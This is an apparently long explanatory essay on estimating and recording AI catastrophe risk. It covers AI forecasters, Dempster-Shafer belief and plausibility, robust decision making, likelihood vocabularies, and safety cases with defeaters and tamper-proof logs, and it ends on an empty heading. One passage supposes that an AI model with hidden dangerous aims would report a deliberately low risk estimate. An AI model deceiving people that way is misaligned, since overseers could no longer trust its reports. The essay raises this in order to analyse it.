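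AI models can answer hundreds of questions a week about different dates and levels of harm, while a human panel takes months to recruit and question, and its members tire. The models are also good forecasters. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) points out that parity here means the two were statistically indistinguishable. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar finding from the forecasting site Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points a year earlier, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual program.

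These contests are about ordinary questions that resolve within months. They show that AI models can gather and weigh evidence and state sensible probabilities, so an assessor who needs a forecast of next year's fraud losses has good reason to use the models. But the contests give hardly any evidence about whether 0.47% is a better estimate than 0.05% or 5%. The record of human forecasters shows that accuracy on short-term questions does little to settle such estimates. The AI models forecast about as well as superforecasters, but their 12.3% for 2100 is nearly six times the 2.1% that superforecasters gave in 2022, and almost the same as the AI experts' 12%. Four years of news may explain some of the difference from the superforecasters, but the contests cannot show how much.

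No one can correct the models' estimates for a known bias either. The simulated experts in the cyber study gave lower estimates than the humans, while AIRO's models give higher estimates than humans for 2050 and 2100. The two studies used different questions and models, and a correction derived from one would make the other's estimates worse.

Using AI to estimate the risk from AI is also partly circular. The models learned about the subject from human writing and can look up the human panels' forecasts online, so when their forecasts match the experts', they may simply be repeating them. All four models at launch came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose products could cause the catastrophe. Even if neither company intends any bias, training can make a model more reassuring or more alarmed about AI, which can affect every forecast it makes. Taking the median of the four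 forecasts does little to correct such bias when the models share training data and methods.

The circularity is worst in the scenarios that matter most, because a model that had dangerous aims and could hide them would have a reason to report a low risk. If there is a 10% chance that a flaw shared by all four models makes their estimate for 2030 ten times too low, the corrected figure is 0.9 × 0.47% + 0.1 × 4.7%, or about 0.9%, almost double the original 0.47%. The 10% is itself a guess, and the assessor should not ask the same models for it.

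AIRO may be more useful for tracking changes in risk than for estimating its level. If the forecasts jump in the week after a serious incident, readers can see why from the models' rationales and sources. But the institute draws its forecasters from the most capable models available, so the group will change as companies release new ones. If a newer model with an estimate of 7% had replaced the one that gave 1.5%, the median for 2050 would probably have risen even if nothing in the world had changed. To separate changes in risk from changes in the group of models, the institute would have to run the old models alongside their replacements for a while and give both the same news.

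## When is a single probability the wrong answer?

An expert who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% may have weighed a lot of evidence or almost none, and the number doesn't show which. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, considers this a serious defect because most of the uncertainty about such events comes from ignorance. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

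### Belief and plausibility

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. From those three sides, 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the true chance could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6.

In evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, 1/6 is the belief in a star and 4/6 is its plausibility. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, give the general form. An analyst spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of possible outcomes, with m(B) for the weight on set B. For any claim A,

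Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B that lie inside A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B that overlap A

For the die, "star" gets a weight of 1/6 and "blank" gets 2/6. The remaining 3/6 goes to the set "star or blank", because each unseen side could be either. That weight adds to the plausibility of a star but not to the belief in one.

An ordinary probability distribution must divide all its weight among the individual possibilities, even when there is no evidence for how to divide it. Sentz and Ferson imagine a breakdown that any one of three components, A, B or C, could have caused. An expert on A gives a 30% chance that A was responsible, but knows nothing about B and C. A common convention is to split the other 70% equally, which gives B and C a precise 35% each despite the expert's ignorance about them. In evidence theory, the 70% stays assigned to "B or C" as a whole.

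Evidence for a claim also gives no support to the opposite claim. In *The simplest Dempster-Shafer design*, a talk by Shafer, a witness, Betty, is reliable with probability 0.9 and reports that a branch has fallen on his car. Her report justifies a belief of 0.9 that it did. The other 0.1 is the probability that she is unreliable. It does not support the claim that no branch fell, because an unreliable witness can still be right. Belief in that claim is 0 until there is evidence for it.

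Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C and plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which gives 1/3 for the die.

Two experts can both report 25% and mean very different things. One has the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0]. She thinks she knows everything relevant, so her belief and plausibility are both 0.25. The other has [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. He has hardly any evidence, so his belief is 0.001 and his plausibility is 0.997. Further research could change his estimate to almost anything, while she would expect to learn little from it.

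Lohn also shows that the 250-fold gap between sceptics and people concerned about AI risk could exist even if both groups agreed on the case for catastrophe. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would report 0.1%, and a concerned expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would report 25%. They would differ only over the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know. The reasons the two groups gave suggest that they also disagreed about the case for catastrophe, but nobody asked them for triplets, so analysts can't calculate by how much.

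The weakest part of this scheme is the conversion to a probability. Someone with modest evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.25, 0, 0.75], would have to report 100%. Another convention splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into 49.9% instead of 25%. A published probability is compatible with many triplets, so an analyst has to ask experts for the triplet directly. Their answers will still be guesses. Lohn concedes that they may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice estimating, and defends them mainly as a way to think and communicate more clearly.

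### When the evidence conflicts

Lohn illustrates conflicting evidence with two witnesses to a murder. Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, while Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. There was only one killer, so the witnesses cannot both be reliable.

| Peacock | Scarlett | Weight | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | Impossible |
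| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | Mustard did it |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | Plum did it |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | Nothing |

An analyst can combine the two accusations with Dempster's rule, which is meant for independent evidence. She discards the impossible case and divides the other weights by their sum, 0.40. The belief that Mustard did it is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. The plausibility also includes the case in which neither witness is reliable, so it is 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. In general, if K is the total weight of the contradictory cases,

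m(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) / (1 − K)

where the sum runs over all sets B and C whose overlap is exactly A.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected in 1984 that the rule can give absurd results when sources strongly conflict. As Sentz and Ferson retell his example, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales the 0.0001 up to 1, so it assigns a probability of 100% to a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely.

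The inputs may be at fault rather than the rule, because each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis a weight of exactly zero. If the analyst considers each doctor 99% reliable and assigns the remaining 1% to ignorance, the belief in a tumour drops from 1 to about 0.015, while meningitis and concussion get about 0.49 each. Using ordinary probability would not have helped, since multiplying the original figures as probabilities also makes the tumour certain. *Zadeh Example*, part of the documentation for a statistics program, instead assumes only that at least one doctor is right, and the plausibility of a tumour falls to about 2%. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* rejects the rule altogether, arguing that it cannot manage conflict and can let one source dictate the result.

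Ron Yager proposed counting the conflict as ignorance. With the two witnesses, this gives a belief of 0.20 that Mustard did it and a plausibility of 0.85. For the patient, it gives a belief of 0.0001 in a tumour, which Sentz and Ferson also find odd because it is far below the 1% that each doctor gave.

The choice of rule for combining expert judgments can change an AI risk estimate considerably. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each has no view on the remaining probability, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 32%, higher than either figure because each expert adds a separate reason to expect a catastrophe. If each regards the rest as evidence against a catastrophe, the rule gives 4.2%. Both results assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same papers, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric average,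 which gives 17% in both cases. Experts on AI mostly rely on the same published tests, so pooling will usually be easier to defend than Dempster's rule.

### Intervals and boxes

An analyst can also state a lowest and a highest probability, such as 0.1% and 2%. Belief and plausibility can sometimes serve as these limits, but Lohn warns that they may not be valid limits after an analyst combines conflicting testimony.

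A probability box applies the same idea to a quantity, such as annual losses. An ordinary risk curve gives one probability that losses will reach each level, while a box gives the lowest and highest probabilities that fit what the analyst knows. Suppose she knows only that losses average $67.5 million a year and are never negative. The chance that they reach $675 million in a given year is at most 10%, because a higher chance would push the average above $67.5 million. It could be as low as zero. She could get a single figure by assuming a shape for the distribution, but the precision would come from her assumption. Data on past losses would narrow the box.

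### Surprises and price tags

Intervals do not account for outcomes missing from the list. Kaplan and Garrick added a row labelled "other" for these, but Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, points out that nobody knows what probability to give it. Suppose an analyst expects the first serious misuse of a model to take one of three forms. She gives each 30% and reserves 10% for anything else. Then she thinks of two more forms that seem just as likely as the first three. She must either split the 10% between them, which is too little, or lower the original three probabilities although she has learned nothing new about those forms.

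The economist G. L. S. Shackle avoided this by asking how much an outcome would surprise people. Its potential surprise is zero if they see no obstacle to it and at its maximum if they think it impossible. These ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total, so all five forms of misuse and "something else" can each have zero potential surprise.

Shackle was especially interested in decisions that permanently change the situation in which people make them. A company makes such a decision when it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define it). It cannot take them back, and the responses of rivals, criminals and regulators will create possibilities that did not exist when it assessed the risk.

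Derbyshire's main example is the British government's response to COVID-19 in early 2020. The government first modelled the disease's spread, using transmission estimates that turned out too low, and this contributed to a two-week delay in imposing a strict quarantine. Derbyshire cites an estimate that acting one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. Ministers might have acted sooner if they had asked whether much faster spread would surprise them. But it is easy to pick the right outcome to worry about in hindsight. Many frightening outcomes are unsurprising at the start of a crisis, and if they all have a surprise rating of zero, the ratings don't help decide which to prepare for.

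Insurers can estimate the damage from an event without estimating its likelihood. Since 2017, the US Treasury has required most insurers that offer terrorism cover to take part in an annual survey, in which they must now also estimate the cost of an imaginary attack. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI. The existing programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

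In a 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a fuel-laden cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. *TRIA has never paid a claim* (Recamara, 2026) reports modelled insured losses of $14.6 billion, 88% of them in a category of cover that the terrorism insurance law was not meant to handle. Congress could close that gap, and insurers could check their reserves, without agreeing on how likely the attack is.

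Deciding how much to spend on preventing a loss requires a probability. A $14.6 billion loss costs an average of $146 million a year if its annual probability is 1 in 100, but only $1.5 million if it is 1 in 10,000. Carpenter and colleagues expect the pricing exercise to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. Pricing alone can't do this, because the least plausible scenario may have the highest price. *Dark Speculation*, an earlier paper by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), proposes a method better suited to that purpose, in which one group writes detailed scenarios and an independent group of underwriters estimates both their losses and their probabilities.

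### Choices that survive many futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed robust decision making for cases where the parties can't agree on a forecast. Analysts use computer models to test each of several possible actions in hundreds or thousands of futures. They look for the conditions under which an action fails, then revise the action and test it again. They prefer an action that does tolerably well in most futures to one that does best in the future they consider most likely.

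A common measure is regret, the gap between an action's result and the best result any action could achieve in the same future. The table gives invented net benefits for a release decision, in millions of dollars, with regret in brackets.

| Future | Full release | Vetted customers only | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards hold | 100 (0) | 70 (30) | 0 (100) |
| Criminals break the safeguards | −400 (400) | −20 (20) | 0 (0) |
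| A rival releases a similar model | 60 (0) | 50 (10) | −60 (120) |
| Largest regret | 400 | 30 | 120 |

In the third future, criminals have a similar model anyway, so withholding this one only keeps it from people who would use it for defence. Release to vetted customers is not the best choice in any row, but it is never more than $30 million behind the best.

People can also use the table to see how closely they need to agree. If we ignore the rival, full release beats vetted release only if the chance that criminals break the safeguards is below about 7%. Withholding the model beats vetted release only if that chance is above about 78%. Two experts who put the chance at 10% and 70% can therefore both support vetted release, even though they disagree sharply about the risk.

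The result depends on which futures the analysts include. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) observes that restricting access to AI reduces some risks and worsens others, such as the concentration of power. If analysts leave out that danger, vetted release will look better than it is. Including a far-fetched future can also change the result. Suppose someone adds a row in which full release leads to a vaccine worth $5 billion, while the other two options bring in $100 million at most. The largest regret for vetted release rises to $4.9 billion, while for full release it stays at $400 million. Full release then has the smallest maximum regret, however unlikely the vaccine is.

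Anyone who minimises the largest regret therefore needs at least a rough judgement of probability to decide which futures are too improbable to count. The table is more useful for finding the probabilities that would change the decision and for suggesting better options. Some measures help in almost every row. For example, backup systems let a hospital recover from a cyberattack whether the attackers used this model, a rival's model or no model.

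### Words for likelihood and words for confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence agencies express likelihood in words with defined ranges, and rate their confidence separately. The IPCC bases its confidence rating on the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. Intelligence analysts are not allowed to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. Someone assessing an AI model and following their example might write that the model is unlikely to enable a major attack, and add in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgement is low because testing lasted only a week.

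| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the intelligence scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. Neither scale is much use for rare disasters. The IPCC's lowest term covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a million, and the intelligence scale doesn't go below 1%. When an AI company rates a risk "very low" without defining the term, readers don't even know what range of probabilities it covers.

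People disagree widely about what undefined terms mean. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, had meant a probability of about 65%. He asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Published definitions do not entirely solve the problem. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. Readers took the probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numerical range, so an assessor who uses such terms should print the range beside them every time.

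### The case for one number

Defenders of precise probability argue that anyone who makes a decision relies on a probability, whether or not they state it. If a company chooses full release in the table above without considering the rival, it acts as if the chance of broken safeguards were below about 7%. If the company doesn't state that probability, outsiders cannot compare its assumption with the evidence.

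Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) shows how using an interval can lead someone to turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose she puts the probability of an event between 10% and 80%. One bet costs her $10 if the event happens and pays $15 if it doesn't. Its expected value is +$12.50 at 10% and −$5 at 80%, so she may reasonably refuse. Another bet pays $15 if the event happens and costs $10 if it doesn't. Its expected value runs from −$7.50 to +$10, so she may refuse that too. But taking both bets would have earned her $5 whatever happened. With any single probability, she would have accepted at least one of them. She can avoid the mistake by considering the two bets together, but a company that decides on one safeguard this year and another next year may not be able to.

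Developers can also use a wide interval to justify almost any decision. A developer who puts the chance of broken safeguards between 0.1% and 30% can cite the low end to defend full release and the high end to defend caution. An assessor who fears blame might give a range like this for every model.

An analyst who gave a range for a probability would be hard to hold to account, because a range from 0 to 100% is never wrong. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove that no numerical score rewards honest intervals the way the Brier score rewards honest single probabilities. Analysts can score a range for the number of attacks next year because they will learn the number, but they can't score a range for the probability of a single event in the same way, because they never learn the true probability.

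Evidence also suggests that forecasters' precise figures contain real information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to coarser categories, including the seven that US intelligence uses. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters' accuracy fell most. But the tournament's questions resolved fairly quickly, so the result gives little reason to think experts can distinguish a 2% risk of catastrophe by 2100 from a 3% risk.

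An assessor who gives a single probability can still show how much she doesn't know. If you had a fair coin and a trick coin that always lands on the same side, but didn't know which side, you would give heads a 50% chance on the first toss of each. After one toss, you would stay at 50% for the fair coin and move to 0% or 100% for the trick coin. An assessor can convey the same difference by stating how far particular test results would change her estimate. She could also give a probability distribution over the possible values. Lohn objects that a distribution imposes a structure that the evidence rarely justifies, but the triplet has a similar weakness, since few experts could explain why their ignorance is 0.996 and not 0.9.

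The best reply to defenders of single probabilities is that a decision can depend on a difference in probability too small for the evidence to justify. Suppose a policy would do either enormous good or equally enormous harm. Alice puts the chance of good at 51%, Bob puts it at 49%, and both admit they could easily have given the other's figure. If they maximise expected value, Alice will recommend the policy, Bob will oppose it, and both will think a great deal is at stake. If they accept that the evidence does not settle the question, they can delay, investigate or look for a policy acceptable in either case.

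Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who often criticizes belief functions but grants that they are "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Describing evidence may be their best use. An assessor can report belief and plausibility to show readers how much is unknown, and still use a probability to choose between actions.

### Matching the method to the decision

A single probability works best for decisions that people make often and whose results they can soon check, such as setting fraud insurance premiums or choosing between safeguards with similar aims. Errors partly cancel out over many decisions, and people can find the remaining errors by comparing their estimates with actual losses.

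An interval may be enough when a regulator has set a limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000. If the range is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000, the model passes, and a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision. If the range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, it includes the limit, so the regulator needs a rule about who bears the burden of uncertainty. Requiring the upper end to be below the limit gives the developer a reason to fund research that narrows the range. If only the lower end has to be below the limit, a developer who knows very little about the risk can pass by reporting a wide range.

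The gap between belief and plausibility matters most when a company is deciding whether to run more tests before it acts. If the gap is large, tests could change the decision, but the company still has to ask whether any test it can afford would do so. Potential surprise is useful earlier, when assessors are listing scenarios and are likely to dismiss some too soon. Priced scenarios suit hospitals, insurers and emergency planners, who must be prepared for an event even if they cannot influence its likelihood.

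Robust decision making takes the most work, so it makes most sense for choices that are hard to reverse and on which experts disagree about the basic model of the risks, such as publishing the weights of a powerful system. A company that uses it should still record a probability for each future in its table, because a later reviewer cannot score a list of futures that the company only called possible.

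## How should the reasoning be recorded so that others can check it later?

Suppose a developer plans to release a new AI model to vetted customers. Its safety team estimates a 0.5% chance that criminals will use the model to shut down a hospital's computers in the first six months. Someone who wants to check that figure two years later has to reconstruct the question the team asked, the version of the system it assessed, the evidence it had at the time, its assumptions, how it got from the evidence to the estimate, any dissent, the estimate itself and the decision the estimate informed.

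A single missing item can prevent an auditor from checking an assessment. If the team did not define "shut down", the auditor cannot tell whether an hour's outage counts. If it did not record which version of the model it tested, the auditor cannot tell whether that version had the web access that customers later received. If the evidence has no dates, the auditor cannot tell whether the team ignored a warning or received it afterwards. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that one failed assumption can invalidate a whole assessment, so their method has assessors write down the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind each estimate.

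### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often record such reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

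One common layout is a tree of claims, arguments and evidence (CAE). In the hospital example, the top claim is that the risk is below 1%, a limit that the company has set for itself. Three claims support it. Vetting turns most criminals away, the safeguards will probably hold for six months, and most attacks would fail even with the model's help. Each of these rests on evidence, such as a trial in which the company's staff approved only 8 of 40 fake applications. An argument explains why the supporting items justify the claim above them. Here it is that criminals must get through all three barriers, so the team can multiply the three probabilities:

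20% × 25% × 10% = 0.5%

In goal structuring notation (GSN), which uses a similar tree, a claim is a "goal" and an argument step is a "strategy", and there are separate symbols for context and assumptions. Including the argument steps matters more than the choice of notation. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI framework for placing evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. A reader can look up the test results but cannot see why they would justify so strong a claim.

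### Doubts as part of the case

People who build a case for a system tend to notice whatever supports it. To counter this, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter version of the method in which every argument step is deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. This usually requires a "side claim". In the hospital example, the side claim is that criminals have no other way to use the model. Once the team has written that down, somebody is likely to object that criminals could skip the vetting by stealing a customer's account. If the team cannot yet support a side claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest leaving a "something missing here" marker in the tree so that the gap stays visible.

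Assurance 2.0 also requires a thorough search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference between them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) names three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a report that a customer has already got past the safeguards. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the testers having less skill than a criminal. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference, such as the stolen account. Bloomfield and Rushby instead use "undercutting" for inadequate evidence, so a team should define these terms in its record.

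For each defeater, the team has to show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or knowingly accept it as a residual doubt. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the safety case is incomplete until the team has done this for every defeater. For example, the company could deal with the stolen account by requiring customers to log in with a physical key.

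Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose twelve testers spent two weeks trying to get past the safeguards, and all of them failed. Write e for this result and c for the claim that the safeguards will hold for six months. One measure of the weight of the evidence is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

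If the testers would fail 90% of the time against safeguards that will hold, and 30% of the time against safeguards that won't, the weight is (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.5. If the testers were so unskilled that they would fail 90% of the time in both cases, the weight is zero, and their two weeks of work provide no evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby think rough grades such as "low" and "high" are usually enough, because most of the benefit comes from asking the question.

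The same two probabilities explain the 25% in the team's calculation. Criminals broke the safeguards of four of the company's eight earlier models within six months, so the team started at 50%. After the test, the chance of a break is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%

Teams often record defeaters too vaguely for anyone to check. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, complain that several in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for a good record, and turned these into a one-page card. The card records the claim in doubt, who raised the doubt and their expertise, when it applies, how serious it is, what the team did about it and what risk remains. It also has a version number, a date and a status such as "open" or "mitigated".

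Their sample card is about a drone whose sensors sometimes disagree about obstacles. The card calls delays of more than 1.5 seconds a breach of a rule that requires action within 2 seconds. The rule was broken only if some delays exceeded 2 seconds, and a reader can spot the problem because the card gives both figures.

### Where the numbers came from

In the hospital calculation, the 20% comes from a trial and the 10% from a handful of opinions, but the figures alone don't show this difference. In 1990 Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz proposed a notation called NUSAP that does. Its letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the last two add information that ordinary statistics omit. The assessment is an expert's judgement of how reliable the number is, and the pedigree grades how it was produced. Analysts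 usually score the pedigree from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong) on several criteria. The table applies the scheme to the two figures, with invented scores.

| | Criminals pass the vetting | Attack succeeds once the safeguards are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral and unit | 20% of applications | 10% of attacks |
| Spread | 9–36% | 2–30% |
| Assessment | Fairly reliable | Unreliable |
| Pedigree: closeness to the real quantity | 3 | 1 |
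| Pedigree: amount of data | 3 | 1 |
| Pedigree: quality of method | 3 | 2 |
| Pedigree: checks against reality | 1 | 0 |

The grades help the team decide what to study next, though they do not change the estimate. *Towards a Synthesis* describes a diagram for this purpose that compares the strength of each number with its influence on the result. A number that is both weak and influential needs attention first. Varying the vetting figure across its spread moves the total from 0.2% to 0.9%, while varying the attack figure moves it from 0.1% to 1.5%. The attack figure also has the worse pedigree, so the team should spend its next month on it.

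Analysts can grade assumptions in the same way. *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment* (Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues, 2005) did so in four case studies and found that the scheme also worked for complex models. The scores are expert judgements, though, and averaging them can hide a zero. A well-documented guess that has never been checked against reality may look reliable because it scores well on three other criteria.

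An assessor can also state how far each source moved her view. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, promoted this practice as part of "reasoning transparency" in a 2017 guide by Luke Muehlhauser. The guide advises authors to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, mark which considerations matter most, and give their confidence in each major claim and the kind of support they have for it. A study the author examined closely deserves more trust than one she skimmed, but readers can't tell the two apart from a list of references.

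In the hospital example, an assessor might write that she started at 50% based on the record of earlier models, lowered her estimate to 25% after the two-week test, and did not change it after reading a rival's reassuring blog post. If someone later discovers that the test was faulty, a reader will know that her estimate should go back to 50%. She should write this down as she works, because people easily misremember what persuaded them.

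Full transparency takes a lot of work, and the guide says most analysts should put less effort into it than the charity evaluator GiveWell does. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, supported sharing lessons but doubted that a funder should publish nearly all of its reasoning. An AI developer has another reason to withhold details, because a detailed account of how an attack would work could help an attacker. The developer can still write a full record and show the sensitive parts only to auditors.

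### When to reopen an assessment

An assumption register is a list, kept up to date, of the assumptions an assessment depends on, with the evidence for each and the signs that would show it is wrong. The 20% in the hospital calculation depends on the assumption that criminals apply for an account only once. The team's evidence might be that few of the applicants it rejected for the previous model applied again. A run of applications with the same payment details would suggest that the assumption has failed. If criminals apply five times, the chance that staff approve at least one application is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the total risk rises to 1.7%.

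Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording a confidence level for each assumption, so that the people maintaining a risk model know which assumptions to check first when new information arrives, for example from threat intelligence, incident databases or logs of how customers use the AI model. Outsiders rarely have access to those logs, so they cannot tell whether a warning sign has appeared unless the developer shares the data.

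Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants disagreed about how often to update a risk model, but generally agreed that updates should respond to changes in the evidence rather than only follow a schedule. Plausible triggers are the release of a much stronger model, a new kind of attack, a new evaluation result, and the failure of a core assumption. A company that reviews its assessments once a year would take six months on average to respond to such an event, and may have replaced the model by then. If no such event occurred that year, it would repeat the work unnecessarily.

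Triggers have weaknesses that fixed dates do not. A busy team can decide that a new model is not "much stronger" unless the register defines the term, for example as ten more points on a named test. Gradual change may never set off a trigger, as when customers connect a model to one more tool each week. A trigger also fails if nobody is watching for the event. A sensible assessment has both specific triggers and a date on which it expires if none of them has occurred.

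### Preventing later changes

A forecast is good evidence of what a team believed only if nobody could have altered it once the outcome was known. The team can deposit a dated copy with an outside body. If the forecast is secret, the team can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short string of characters calculated from its contents. Changing one digit of the forecast produces a completely different hash, and constructing another file with the same hash is extremely hard. When the team later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that it matches. The file should include some random text, because otherwise an outsider could work out the forecast by hashing every likely percentage until one matched.

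A dishonest company could still seal two forecasts, one of 0.1% and one of 5%, and reveal whichever looks better. To prevent this, an outside body can number every forecast it receives from the company and publish the total.

Thresholds need similar protection. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards if its model completes more than 4 of 20 hacking tasks drawn at random from a large pool. A model with a true success rate of 30% has a 24% chance of staying at or below the threshold through luck. If the company runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to 74%. The company should therefore fix the threshold, the number of runs, the pool of tasks and the model's settings in advance. Jackson and colleagues expect thresholds fixed in advance to require simpler and more repeatable risk models than exploratory work does.

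An auditor can discover the other four runs only if the company has preserved its evaluation logs. A useful log covers every run, including failed and abandoned ones, and records the model version, the instructions and tools the testers gave the model, its full output and the scoring rules. If each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, removing one from the middle leaves a visible break.

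The assessment itself should also have a version history. If the estimate fell from 2% to 0.8% in the week before launch, an auditor should be able to see which input changed, who changed it and why. The change may be justified, for example by a new safeguard. These measures can't prove that the original entries were honest, but they do stop anyone from secretly altering them later to look better.

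### A complete record

The table sets out the team's record for the hospital claim. All of it is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What is the chance that, between 1 June and 30 November, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers for at least 24 hours, in an attack that would have failed without it? |
| System | Model version 4.2 with web access and version 7 of the safeguards, for vetted customers only |
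| Evidence on 20 May | (a) Staff approved 8 of 40 fake applications. (b) Criminals broke the safeguards of four of eight earlier models within six months. (c) Twelve testers failed to break the current ones in two weeks. (d) Five specialists gave a median chance of 10% that an attack succeeds once the safeguards are broken. |
| Assumptions | Criminals apply for an account once. They cannot use a stolen account, because customers log in with a physical key. |
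| Inference | (b) gives a 50% chance that criminals break the safeguards, and (c) lowers it to 25%. 20% × 25% × 10% = 0.5%. |
| Estimate | 0.5%, or 0.1% to 1.5% across the specialists' answers |
| Dissent | One specialist put the chance in (d) at 30%, because many hospitals run outdated software. |
| Defeater | The testers may be less skilled than criminals. The team's reply is that eight of the twelve broke the previous model's safeguards within a week. |
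| Would overturn the estimate | A working method of getting past the safeguards, whoever finds it |
| Decision | Release to vetted customers, because the estimate is below the 1% limit that the board set on 2 April |
| Reopen | After any such method, a serious incident, a much stronger model (ten more points on a named hacking test), a new evaluation result or repeated applications, and on 30 November at the latest |

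An auditor can test the decision by changing one entry at a time. If she rejects the team's reply to the defeater and gives the two-week test no weight, the chance that criminals break the safeguards goes back to 50%. The total is then 1%, which is no longer below the limit. If a researcher publishes a working method in August, that chance rises to 100% and the total to 2%, so the company has to withdraw the model or explain why it is ignoring its own limit. The auditor may also think the company should have required the whole range to be below 1%, in which case it should not have released the model.

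### The Nimrod safety case

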